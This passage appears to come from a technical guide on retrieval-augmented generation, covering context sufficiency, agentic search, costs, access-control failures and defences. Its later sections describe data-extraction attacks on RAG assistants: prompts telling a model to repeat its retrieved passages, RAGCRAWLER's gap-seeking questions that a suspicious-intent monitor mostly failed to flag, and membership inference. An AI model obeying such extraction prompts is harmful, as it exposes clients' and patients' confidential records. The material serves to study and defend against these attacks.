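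Retrieved passages can be accurate and relevant but still not contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if its information gives the question a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because he might live in Paris, Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so a message with a false account number is sufficient context for a question asking for that number.

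This lets a system check whether the context is sufficient without knowing the right answer. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for this check, and its labels matched human labels on 93 per cent of 115 test cases. They then used it to sort questions from three public benchmarks. In one benchmark, 55.4 per cent of the questions had insufficient context.

Retrieval made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent of questions without retrieval and 52 per cent with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100 per cent to 18.6 per cent. Part of this drop is welcome, because retrieval supplied many answers. But when the retrieved passages lacked enough information, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

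A rule that the model must decline whenever the context is insufficient would have lost many correct answers on the benchmarks, because the leading models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly. They had learned some of the answers in training and could guess others, such as those to yes-or-no questions. The rule should do less harm with a firm's private files, because the model will have learned less about them in training and a correct guess is of little use.

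Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict errors from whether the context was sufficient and how confident the language model was in its answer. The system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. This raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by up to 2 to 10 per cent, depending on the model and the benchmark. They also tried training language models on examples with the answer "I don't know", but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

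### Searching in a loop

So far the system has searched once and then answered. In agentic retrieval, the model writes its own searches. If a director asks which projects had late deliveries this year, the process runs as follows:

1. The application sends the model the question and a description of the tools it can use, such as one that searches the project files and one that opens a file.
2. The model writes a search, perhaps for "delivery delayed".
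3. Software outside the model runs the search and adds the results to the prompt.
4. The model reads them and either answers or writes another search, for instance with the name of a supplier that it has just found.
5. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a limit that the operator has set.

A connector extends this loop to a mail server or file store. The employee signs in to the mail system and approves the connection. The mail system then issues a token, a credential that lets the connector act on her behalf. When the model writes a search, the connector passes it to the mail server with the token. The server searches its own index and returns the matching messages, and the model can then request a whole thread or an attachment.

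Both arrangements let the model reach more documents. For example, it can search project by project to answer the director. A connector can also find a message that arrived a minute ago, before any separate index would have included it. But the connector can reach everything the token covers, which may be far more than the question needs. And since the model chooses each search based on what it has just read, a misleading result can lead it to search for the wrong thing next.

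The loop also costs more, because the model processes the earlier results again at every step. Anthropic's *Pricing* counts tool results as input tokens, and it counts web search results this way both within a turn and in later turns of the conversation. If each search returns ten passages of 400 tokens, the model processes 4,000 tokens of passages after the first search, 8,000 after the second, and 20,000 after the fifth. The total over five searches is 60,000 tokens, 15 times as many as with a single search, though the provider may charge less for the repeated part.

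*Agentic-R* (2026) reports that retrievers tuned for ordinary RAG did not consistently beat general-purpose ones when an agent did the searching. One likely reason is that they were trained on questions written by people, and agents phrase searches differently. A retriever trained on agents' searches scored about 3.2 points higher than the next best retriever with the researchers' own agent, and about 2 points higher with two other agents.

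### Fine-tuning and whole documents

The main alternatives to retrieval are further training on the firm's own documents, known as fine-tuning, and whole documents in every prompt.

| | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Whole documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Depends on finding the right passages | The model may misremember facts and has no source to cite | The search can't miss anything, but the prompt contains every distraction |
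| Cost | A search and a few thousand tokens per question | Training for each update, then short prompts | Up to a million tokens per question |
| Updating | Index the changed file | Train again | Replace the file |
| Deletion | Remove the passages and their vectors | Train again without the document | Leave the file out |

In an early test, Lewis and colleagues compared retrieval with answering from memory, using real questions that people had typed into Google. Their best retrieval system gave the exact answer 44.5 per cent of the time. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters that answered from memory, scored 34.5 per cent, or 36.6 per cent after extra training designed for such questions. Today's models remember far more public facts, but private files were not in their training data.

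The same researchers showed that the system's knowledge can be updated by replacing the index, without retraining the model. They built one index from Wikipedia in December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked the system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between those dates. It named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12 per cent for the 2016 leaders and 4 per cent for the 2018 leaders.

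Deletion works the same way, provided the firm also removes copies from logs and caches. This matters most when the law requires the firm to erase someone's data. A fine-tuned model does not store the document in any single place, so the reliable way to remove it is to fine-tune the original model again without it. Fine-tuning also puts the contents of every document into one set of parameters, which the intern and the HR officer both use.

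Fine-tuning may still help with tone, format or specialist vocabulary, and a firm can combine it with retrieval. But fine-tuning has become harder to buy from at least one large provider. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, states that fine-tuning is closed to new users and lists only two older, deprecated models for existing users.

### What a million tokens cost

If the firm put 2,000 pages of 500 tokens each into every prompt, each question would require 1 million input tokens for the documents. Ten retrieved passages of 400 tokens each would require 4,000. In late 2026 Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for its model Claude Opus 5.5, so the passages cost $0.016 per question and the full set costs $4.00, or 250 times as much. The answer costs the same in both cases. At 1,000 questions a day, the firm would pay $16 for passages or $4,000 for whole documents.

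Prompt caching narrows the gap because the provider stores its processed version of the documents and reuses it for later questions. For Opus 5.5, storing a million tokens for five minutes costs $5.00, and each question that reuses them costs $0.20. Ten questions within those five minutes therefore cost $5.00 + 9 × $0.20 = $6.80, compared with $40.00 without caching and $0.16 with retrieval. Even a question that reuses the cache costs 12.5 times as much as one answered from ten freshly retrieved passages.

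Caching requires the stored part of the prompt to stay the same, so the documents have to come before the question. It works best when many people ask about the same documents in quick succession. Employees with different access rights need different sets of documents, so they can't share one cached prompt. Caching also makes agentic retrieval cheaper. The five searches above would cost $0.24 at the normal price but about $0.11 if the system cached each batch of results as it arrived.

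To use retrieval, the firm has to build and maintain an index or pay someone else to do it. OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 calls for its hosted file search, plus $0.10 per gigabyte per day for storage after the first gigabyte. With GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs $2 per million input tokens, retrieving 4,000 tokens of passages for a question adds $0.008 for the tokens and $0.0025 for the search.

The 2,000 pages might not even fit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. Opus 5.5 accepts 1 million, but the documents would leave no room for the question. Anthropic's engineers recommend skipping retrieval for collections under 200,000 tokens. At that size, a question costs $0.80 without caching and $0.04 when it reuses a cache. A firm might prefer paying that to running an index.

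### Whether an index is still needed

Preparing documents in advance means splitting them, keeping the index up to date and protecting the stored vectors. With a large enough context window, a firm could avoid all of this work by putting the documents straight into the prompt. An agent that searches the original files could avoid most of it. It can open a file at a match and read the surrounding pages, and it always works from the latest version.

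*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) argues for such direct access. According to the paper, most agentic systems still let the model reach the corpus only through a fixed retriever. Programming agents already search code without one, using simple tools such as grep, which finds every line that matches a given pattern.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long chat histories. It tested ten combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the search loop. When the search results went straight into the prompt, grep produced more correct answers in all ten combinations, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points.

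Their other results make this look much less decisive. When the harness wrote results to a file that the model had to open, embedding search won in five of the ten combinations. With GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, grep fell from 93.1 to 55.2 per cent. The harness also mattered about as much as the search method. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1 per cent in the researchers' own harness and 76.7 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. A second experiment varied how much irrelevant conversation the history contained. With the complete history, embedding search was ahead in five of the nine combinations reported for both methods.

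The setting also favours grep, because many of the questions ask for a date, number or preference that appears word for word in the chat, and each history has only 39 to 66 sessions. Sen and colleagues don't claim that grep is better in general. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) makes a bolder claim in its title, but its baseline gave only five passages to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024.

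Putting all of a large corpus in the prompt is expensive and can distract the model. Grep has to scan the text again for every search, which takes longer as the corpus grows. Like other keyword searches, it also misses synonyms unless the agent tries them. A connector to a mail server still relies on an index, because the server uses its own.

Agents and indexes also work well together. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) treats different kinds of index as interchangeable back ends for the same agent. One kind stores embeddings, while another, GraphRAG, stores a network of the people, things and relations mentioned in the documents. The example firm could give its agent keyword search, embedding search and a tool for opening the original report when a passage looks incomplete. It could also put small, stable collections, such as a staff handbook, into the prompt whole.

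## Deciding which documents a user's question may reach

Before any text reaches the model, the system has to work out which documents the person asking the question may read. A salary review, unlike a staff handbook, can't go into every employee's prompt. Telling the model to keep a passage confidential is a weak safeguard, since the model may still use whatever is in its prompt. If the permissions or the checks are wrong, an ordinary question can expose private text to the wrong reader, even without an attacker.

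### Files shared too widely

Suppose an HR officer at the example firm saves a reorganisation plan to a site that every employee can open because of an old setting. Nobody reads it for months because nobody knows it is there. Then an employee asks the assistant who will approve purchases next year, and the retriever selects the plan as the closest match. The employee has permission to open the file, so every check passes. Microsoft uses a similar example for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office files and mail, and lists such oversharing among the most common risks of deploying it.

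Oversharing does harm even without an assistant. In February 2024 an employee of the University of Agder in Norway found documents with personal data in open Teams folders. The case affected about 16,000 people, and the university was fined 150,000 kroner (about $13,870), according to GRIP's *Norwegian university fined for GDPR violations when using Microsoft Teams*. An assistant makes such folders much easier to find. The Norwegian data protection authority examined Copilot with another university, NTNU, in *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024). The authority warns that Copilot can reach everything its user can, and so strongly amplifies the effects of poor access control. NTNU decided it wasn't ready to give Copilot to all its staff, partly because its information management wasn't in good enough order.

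Microsoft's *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint* lists several common causes of oversharing, including sites set to public, a default that shares new files with everyone, and folders that no longer inherit their site's permissions. Microsoft suggests an optional pilot in which a small group of users can search up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. Administrators can also hide a sensitive site from Copilot. This is quick, but anyone with the link can still open the site, so the firm still has to correct its permissions.

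### Whose identity the search uses

The software that builds the index needs to read every document, so it usually runs under a service account with wide access. Searches that answer users' questions shouldn't use this account, because an intern who asked about pay could then get an answer drawn from private HR files. If the search runs under the intern's own identity, it can reach only documents the intern could open. Copilot searches under the user's identity, and Microsoft states that it shows only organisational data the user has permission to view.

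As with any authorisation decision, the system must take the user's identity from the login, not from the model. If several people will read the answer, as when an HR officer asks a question in a group chat, the search should cover only documents that all of them may read.

A user's permissions may also be wider than the task requires. An HR officer who wants help with a job advertisement doesn't need sick notes in the prompt. The joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) covers this in its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). Under this guidance, employees who use a RAG system for different purposes should have a separate role for each, and the system must assign the right one before they ask a question. Narrow roles also limit what an attacker can reach by manipulating the officer's assistant.

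### Copied permissions and live checks

The file server keeps an access control list for each document, which records the users or groups that may read it. A RAG system can copy these lists into its index or check with the server each time. Copied lists are fast to check, and the retriever can use them to narrow the search, but they go out of date. Live checks use current permissions, but each one takes time, and they can't narrow the search if they run only on its finished results.

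Suppose the firm copies the access lists into the index every night at 2:00 a.m. A contractor leaves the Heron project at 9:00 a.m., and the project manager removes him from the file server at once. He can still find Heron passages through the assistant for another 17 hours. If the firm instead stores the group name "Heron members" with each passage and looks up the contractor's groups when he asks a question, his removal from the group takes effect immediately. But if the manager withdraws the whole group's access to a file, the index won't reflect that until the next copy.

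Showing a document to someone who has lost access is worse than hiding one from someone who has just gained it, so the firm can process withdrawals at once and let new permissions wait for the nightly copy. It can also use the copied lists for the search, then check permissions live for the 20 or so selected passages before they enter the prompt. If the server doesn't respond, the system should leave the passage out. A connector that searches the mail server directly with the user's token doesn't need the copied list, because the server applies its own current permissions.

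### Filtering before or after the search

Filtering after the search is easy to add because the search stays the same, but it works badly for users who are allowed to read few of the passages. Suppose the intern may read 2 per cent of them, and that these permissions are unrelated to relevance. Of ten results, an average of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 pass the filter, and the probability that none passes is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent. The search would have to return 149 passages to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that the intern may read, and 500 to include ten on average.

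In practice, permission and relevance are related. A member of the Heron team who asks about Heron will mostly find passages she is allowed to read. An intern who asks about salaries may find no passages he is allowed to read among the first several hundred results, even if the staff handbook, which is open to him, has a page on pay scales.

Filtering first avoids this, because the search considers only permitted passages. It also takes little computation in a small corpus. If the firm has 100,000 passages, the intern's 2 per cent is 2,000, and the system can compare the question with all of them. Milvus, a widely used vector database, scans all the permitted items when fewer than 3 per cent match the filter, according to *EMA* (2026). With 100 million passages, however, 2 per cent is 2 million, and scanning them all for every question takes a lot of computation.

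Permission filters can disrupt the approximate search used for large collections, especially when it follows links between neighbouring vectors, as in the graph index HNSW. If each vector has 32 links and 2 per cent of passages are permitted, a vector has on average only 32 × 0.02 = 0.64 permitted neighbours. A search that follows only links to permitted passages soon runs out of links. It can also go through forbidden passages, but then it must discard most of the passages it examines.

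*Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) measured this effect by tuning several methods to find 90 per cent of the correct results. With narrow filters, HNSW followed by filtering often failed to reach that level, as did ACORN, a graph method designed for filtered search. Methods that group vectors into clusters reached it reliably. The paper attributes this to their wider exploration, whereas HNSW stops exploring as it closes in on its target.

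Those filters selected a range of values, such as a span of dates. Permissions usually depend instead on whether at least one of the user's groups is on a passage's access list. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) tested this kind of condition, which it calls overlap, and found that ACORN performed well. Another method, UNG, was fast and found almost all the right results when labels had to match exactly, but under overlap it became slower and missed more results as the dataset grew. A firm therefore can't assume that a method's results with date filters will hold for access lists.

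Filtering after the search can be the better choice for users with wide access. In *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026), when most items matched the filter, the database extension pgvector, which filters after the search, was as fast as or slightly faster than the library FAISS with filtering before the search. A system could use one method for users with wide access and the other for users with narrow access.

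Newer indexes try to handle both. *EMA* describes one that answered 1.2 to 28 times as many queries per second as the fastest alternative at the same 95 per cent recall, and 5.7 times as many on average. The developers took these measurements themselves, using filters that combined labels with ranges and matched between 1 and 100 per cent of the items.

Published tests don't always cover the intern's case. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) found that most methods performed consistently across different filters, but even its narrowest filter matched 20 per cent of the items. Papers also differ in what they mean by "selectivity". Many use it for the share of items that pass a filter, while *Survey of Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search over the Vector-Scalar Hybrid Data* (2025) uses it for the share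 that the filter removes. The firm should measure recall separately for employees with narrow permissions, because an average over all staff can hide very poor recall for the intern.

### Separate indexes

A company that runs an assistant for 50 customers can give each customer a separate index. If a programmer forgets a filter, the search still can't return another customer's documents. DSK recommends separating data by tenant or function and suggests checking whether this requires splitting some documents while preparing them. The example firm could separate the price annex from a Heron report so that each part has a single audience.

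Separate indexes are less practical inside a firm, where groups overlap. Ten groups allow up to 1,024 combinations of membership, too many to give each its own index. With one index per group, each question from an employee in five groups needs five searches, and a file shared with three groups needs three copies. Filters are therefore more suitable than separate indexes unless the customers or departments share almost nothing.

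*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) also describes attempts to build access rules into the embeddings. One type of scheme rotates the vectors differently for each policy. If *R* is the rotation for the HR folder, *q* is the vector for an HR officer's question and *p* is the vector for an HR passage, then (Rq) · (Rp) = q · p, so the question matches HR passages as well as before. A question with another group's rotation no longer lines up with them. This reduces the need for filters, but rotation also preserves the angles among the HR vectors, so anyone who steals them can still see which passages resemble each other.

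### Permissions in a graph

Some systems keep a graph of the people and things named in the documents. After the search, they can follow shared names from the passages it found to related ones. Suppose a Heron report names the site manager, and so does a note about her sick leave. If the system checks permissions only during the first search, a contractor's question about Heron can bring the note into the prompt in two hops, from the report to the manager's name and from her name to the note.

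Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this happens. The main test ran 350 ordinary questions on 1,000 artificial documents belonging to four organisations on a shared system. Two further tests ran 200 questions each, one on 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron and the other on sections of companies' annual reports. Embedding search with a permission filter returned no forbidden items in any of the three tests. The table shows the results when Thornton added the graph step without a second check.

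| Collection | Questions that brought in forbidden items | Forbidden items per question | All items per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial documents | 95.4% | 16.0 | 110 |
| Enron emails | 69.5% | 7.1 | 45 |
| Annual reports | 8.5% | 0.4 | 39 |

These tests used no planted documents, but the boundaries were partly invented. Thornton treated Enron's departments as separate organisations and assigned confidentiality by keyword, and the annual reports are public. The percentages therefore show that the mechanism works on real text, but a firm can't use them to estimate how much its own system would leak.

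Thornton attributes the differences between the collections to how densely shared names connect the documents in each. But removing the deliberately shared names from the artificial documents hardly changed the proportion of questions affected, because dates, sums of money and general terms also linked documents. A list of sensitive names to avoid would therefore miss many of the paths between documents.

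The remedy is to check every item that the graph step reaches. For a user *u* and an item *v*, the rule is:

auth(u, v) = [tenant(v) = tenant(u)] and [sensitivity(v) ≤ clearance(u)]

With this check, no forbidden items remained in any collection, but that is almost true by definition because the check applies the same rule that Thornton used to count them. The more informative result is that the check added less than a millisecond and kept 56 of the 110 items per question in the main test, compared with 10 from embedding search alone.

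A supplier's name belongs to no single organisation. Thornton gave the names no owner, so the filter removed all of them from the results, including useful ones. The system applied the filter only after it had followed all the links. Checking each item while following links, and stopping at the first one that fails the rule, would save work, but it would also stop at every name and miss the permitted passages beyond it. A system that checks this way must be able to pass through a name without showing it to the user.

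Some graph systems also have a language model write a description of each person or company from the passages that mention them. In extraction tests, *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that most of the text leaked word for word came from these descriptions rather than the source documents. A description of the site manager might combine the Heron report with her sick note. The system should either show it only to people who may read both or write a separate description for each audience.

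Role-based access control, which gives rights to roles such as "HR officer", is often too coarse for cases like these. Xu and colleagues list AC-RAG as a scheme that builds finer-grained authorisation into RAG. Finer rules can cover a single passage and take account of the user's project or purpose. They can restrict a report's price annex to managers without restricting the main text, provided the splitter puts the two in separate passages. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also warns against relying on an identity check before retrieval, because a document open to everyone can still contain an attacker's instructions.

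### Confidential labels that Copilot ignored

Sensitivity labels let a firm keep an assistant from using documents that its user can open. For example, a data loss prevention policy can stop Copilot from using messages that employees have labelled confidential. This protection failed in early 2026, when Copilot Chat used labelled messages from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. In a service notice of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue", according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

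The inbox appears to have been unaffected, but sent replies often quote the messages they answer, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could read whole threads this way. Britain's National Health Service was among the organisations that noticed the fault. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reported that in mid-February Microsoft had still not disclosed how many customers the fault affected.

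Microsoft told the BBC, in a statement quoted by DIGIT, that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The OECD incident record, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), describes privacy breaches, but software wrote that summary. Both accounts can be right, because they concern different rules. The ordinary permissions seem to have held, since the messages were in the user's own mailbox. But the label was supposed to keep Copilot from processing the text at all, and a firm may have promised a client that this wouldn't happen.

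A simple test could have caught the fault. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages normally end up in Sent Items, which makes it an obvious folder to check. After the fix arrived, the site ran its own test with a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot withheld the content but disclosed that it had found an internal reference to the project. A firm that repeats this test should therefore check whether the assistant reveals a document's existence as well as its text.

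### Copies that outlive a permission

Parts of a file's text may remain elsewhere after someone deletes the file or withdraws access to it. Suppose an HR officer asks for the average salary of project managers, and the system caches the answer to save money. When the intern asks the same question, the system returns the cached answer without a search, so no permission filter runs. The system should reuse an answer only for someone who may currently read every document used to produce it. Old conversations pose a similar problem when software copies them into a new prompt. DZone also lists leaks through summaries, tool traces, logs and shared embedding stores.

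Copilot records every interaction, and at NTNU the administrators can read the records. In *Copilot med personvernbriller på*, the Norwegian authority says such a log probably falls under Norway's ban on monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment, although an exception for running the network may apply. A firm that wants logs for security therefore has to decide who may read them and for how long.

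### Deletion and data protection duties

When the documents contain personal data, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the index as well as the originals. The Bavarian data protection commissioner (BayLfD) argues in *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell* that embeddings of personal data usually remain personal data, because a similarity search allows conclusions about the text behind them. Even a file about pumps may contain personal data, since Word and PDF files often store the author's name.

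DSK requires a legal basis for embedding and storing such data. The firm must also check whether embedding a document still serves the purpose for which it collected the data. It should include only the documents it needs and remove or anonymise unnecessary personal details. If the firm meets these duties, DSK accepts that a RAG system may process health data and other sensitive information, because access rules can protect a database but can't control what a model reveals from its training.

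People have rights of access, correction and deletion over the documents, the vector database, the prompts and the answers. DSK regards deletion as feasible in the documents and the database, because the system can find and remove individual entries. Normal retention periods can apply to both. If a former employee is entitled to have her sick notes erased, the firm must find the files, passages and vectors, as well as any context notes, graph descriptions, cached answers and logs that contain the same facts. This is practical only if the system records which documents each derived text came from. When one of the 30 files used to write a description is deleted, the system has to rewrite the description, because it can't cleanly remove what came from that file.

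DSK warns that the model may combine retrieved data about a person with what it learned about them in training, and that this may be impossible to detect from the answer. It adds that connecting an unlawfully trained model to an index does not make its training lawful.

The Norwegian authority expects a data protection impact assessment in most cases where generative AI processes personal data. A firm has to assess each use, or set of similar uses, separately. NTNU had assessed Copilot as a whole, which the authority found insufficient under the GDPR. According to NTNU's *Copilot*, the university withheld Copilot Chat from employees from 19 March 2026 until it had completed new privacy and security assessments.

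## Recovering private text from answers and stored vectors

Permission filters determine which documents a search may use for a particular person, but some assistants have to answer from documents their users may not read. Suppose the example firm offers its clients a maintenance assistant that searches its engineers' repair notes. The assistant may tell a client how to free a stuck valve, but not which other client had the problem or what the repair cost. Arzanipour and colleagues give a medical example, in which someone asks about common side effects of radiation therapy and the answer includes identifiable details from a patient's confidential record.

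A permission filter can't enforce this distinction, because it can only include or exclude whole passages from the prompt. If users are allowed to open every document their searches return, they can't get forbidden material by asking questions, but a departing employee could still use the assistant to copy a lot of material quickly.

### Asking the model to repeat its passages

*LeakDojo* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only send a limited number of questions and read the final answers, without knowing how the system works inside. According to *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), this attacker must get the retriever to return documents that haven't yet been extracted, and get the model to reproduce them closely enough. Early attacks included text on a topic to steer the retriever and an instruction for the model to repeat whatever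 the retriever found. They exploited the assumption that a user's message contains only a question.

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this on 500,000 Enron emails and 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. Each prompt retrieved two documents. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model, 116 of 250 prompts built around random web text produced answers that copied at least 20 tokens from the emails. On the medical conversations the number was 115, and it rose to 183 when the prompts asked about particular diseases, so an attacker who knows what to look for has an advantage.

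In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ten open-weight models on Wikipedia articles that were probably too recent to be in their training data. They scored how closely each answer matched the retrieved text, with 100 for a perfect copy. The best score was 80 among models with 7 billion parameters and 99 among those with about 70 billion. They also tested four of the models before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what users ask. Instruction tuning made the models easier to exploit, raising the score by 66 points on average.

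The same researchers attacked 25 customised versions of ChatGPT in March 2024, and all 25 leaked text from their private files within two queries. With 100 queries, they recovered 41 per cent of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3 per cent of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words). A lower percentage from a larger corpus therefore does not necessarily mean that less text leaked.

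### Copying a corpus with ordinary questions

Newer models refuse many blunt instructions to repeat their context, but an attacker can instead ask ordinary questions and collect the facts in the answers. IKEA, a 2025 attack, builds each question around key terms related to earlier answers. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these questions tend to return to the same few topics. The paper's attack, RAGCRAWLER, keeps a graph of the things and relations mentioned so far and looks for gaps in it. For example, if the answers have revealed the remedy for two faults but not for a third, the next question is about the third.

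Yao and colleagues treat the attack as a coverage problem. An ideal attacker would always ask the question expected to retrieve the most new documents. They prove that this rule achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the coverage of the best possible strategy with the same number of questions. A real attacker can't see which documents the retriever returned, so RAGCRAWLER uses the growth of its graph to estimate how many new documents a question would retrieve. The guarantee doesn't extend to that estimate.

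The experiments used samples of 1,000 documents from each of four collections, and each question retrieved ten documents. The table gives the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the victim's model.

| Collection | Coverage after 1,000 questions, IKEA | Coverage after 1,000 questions, RAGCRAWLER | Questions RAGCRAWLER needed for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (Covid research) | 16.1% | 49.4% | 4,040 |
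| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 51.3% | 66.1% | 1,163 |
| NFCorpus (consumer health) | 50.3% | 79.7% | 595 |
| Healthcare (doctor–patient dialogues) | 68.7% | 80.7% | 568 |

RAGThief, an older attack that uses overt instructions, got nothing from a system that used GPT-4o mini, a model with built-in safeguards. RAGCRAWLER still covered between 46.5 and 79.9 per cent of the documents in that system. RAGCRAWLER cost $0.33 to $0.53 per collection in model fees, excluding any charge for the questions.

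Coverage counts the documents that the retriever selected, but the attacker sees only what the model wrote about them. To test the value of the stolen material, Yao and colleagues used it to build substitute assistants, which answered 38 to 53 per cent of the test questions and refused the rest. The small samples also favour the attacker. In principle, 100 questions that return ten documents each could cover a sample of 1,000. If the firm has 100,000 repair notes, 1,000 such questions can reach at most 10 per cent of them, but that limit would do little to protect a client whose notes were the target.

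Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) judge in *ALDEN* that existing attacks typically extract little data and have limited effect in practice. Their own attack estimates how common each topic is in the corpus and uses those estimates to choose its questions. They report that it works substantially better.

### Telling private text from general knowledge

The attacker also has to work out which parts of an answer came from the corpus, because the model mixes them with what it learned in training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, put the same question to the RAG system and to an ordinary model without the corpus. They then compare each sentence of the first answer with all sentences of the second:

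Sᵢ = max cos(vᵢ, uⱼ), taken over all *j*

Here vᵢ is the embedding of sentence *i* from the RAG system and uⱼ is the embedding of sentence *j* from the ordinary model. A low Sᵢ suggests sentence *i* came from the corpus. The maintenance assistant's advice to drain a pump before winter would probably have a close match in the ordinary model's answer, while a sentence about one client's burst pipe would not. Because "safe" and "unsafe" can have similar embeddings, a second model checks whether matching sentences contradict each other and adjusts the score.

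A trained classifier then picks out the private sentences in the answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, it found 93.55 per cent of them for medical conversations, 95.65 per cent for Enron emails and 80 per cent for a collection that covers several fields. These percentages exclude private sentences in the corpus that never appeared in an answer. Chen and colleagues used 30 questions per collection and kept 30 per cent of the data for testing, so the test sets were probably small. Finding 22 of 23 private sentences, for example, would give 95.65 per cent.

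### Limits on questions and answers

Rate limits slow these attacks but don't stop them. If the firm allows each client 100 questions a day, an attacker can ask 595 questions in six days and 4,040 in 41. With ten accounts, the longer attack takes five days. It would be more useful to limit how many different passages each account can draw from the index. A client who owns three pumps will keep returning to the same notes, while an account that is copying the corpus will keep drawing new passages.

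Checking questions one at a time doesn't work well, because each one looks harmless. Yao and colleagues gave RAGCRAWLER's questions to a language model that looks for suspicious intent, and it flagged 1.07 per cent of them. They think analysing the whole sequence of questions is promising, but they haven't tested it. Rewriting the questions before the search, which some systems do partly to remove unsafe instructions, helped the attacks. It raised RAGCRAWLER's average coverage from 69.0 to 74.1 per cent and RAGThief's from 15.2 to 57.9 per cent, because the clearer questions retrieved more useful documents.

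Output checks can compare each answer with the retrieved passages and block long copied stretches. This works well against instructions to repeat text, but it misses paraphrases. Zeng and colleagues used a second model to reduce each passage to what was relevant to the question before the main model received it. This cut leaks from random prompts by about half but did little against targeted ones, presumably because the summary kept what the attacker had asked for. On the Enron emails, the number of leaked personal details even rose.

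The firm can also retrieve fewer passages per question. On the Covid collection, RAGCRAWLER used 1,000 questions to cover about 28 per cent of the documents when each question retrieved five, and more than 60 per cent when each retrieved 20. A stricter similarity threshold can also limit what is retrieved, but Zeng and colleagues found that setting it too tightly lowers the quality of the answers. For the repair notes, the best protection is probably to remove clients' names and prices before indexing, since nobody needs them to make repairs.

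### Leaks from the model's training data

Retrieval can also reduce how much a language model leaks from its training data, which models sometimes reproduce, including personal details. Zeng and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model whose training data included the Enron emails. They sent it 5,000 prompts designed to elicit email addresses, phone numbers and web links, first without retrieval and then with retrieval from three corpora. The table shows the combined totals for the three kinds of detail.

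| Added to the prompt | Details from training data | Details from the retrieved corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 306 | – |
| Random characters | 103 | – |
| Medical dialogues | 18 | 3 |
| Wikipedia text | 7 | 0 |
| Emails from a web standards body | 42 | 151 |

The model apparently relied on the retrieved text instead of its memory. Random characters also reduced the leak, but much less. This was a clear gain for privacy when the corpus was Wikipedia, but much of the gain disappeared with a corpus of emails, because the model leaked addresses and numbers from those emails instead. The firm's private files are more like the emails than like Wikipedia, so the firm shouldn't count on retrieval to reduce the total personal data in answers. GPT-Neo is also far smaller than current models, and the size of the effect may differ for them.

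### Membership inference

An attacker may only want to know whether a document is in the corpus. *SoK*, a review of 72 papers by Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), calls this a membership inference attack, whether it concerns a model's training data or a RAG system's knowledge base. If the corpus consists of notes on burst pipes, the presence of a client's record reveals that the client had a burst pipe.

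In one version, the attacker takes a copy of the document, hides some of the words and asks the system to fill them in. Correct answers suggest that the retriever found the original. Chen and colleagues object that outsiders rarely have an exact copy of a private document. But a supplier who once sent the firm a letter of complaint, for example, still has the text and may want to know whether the firm kept it.

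The results of such attacks are easy to overrate. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 documents, of which 1 per cent are in the corpus. The attack detects 60 per cent of the members and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the others:

- Correct positives: 100 × 0.60 = 60
- False positives: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- Share of positives that are correct: 60 / (60 + 495) = 11%

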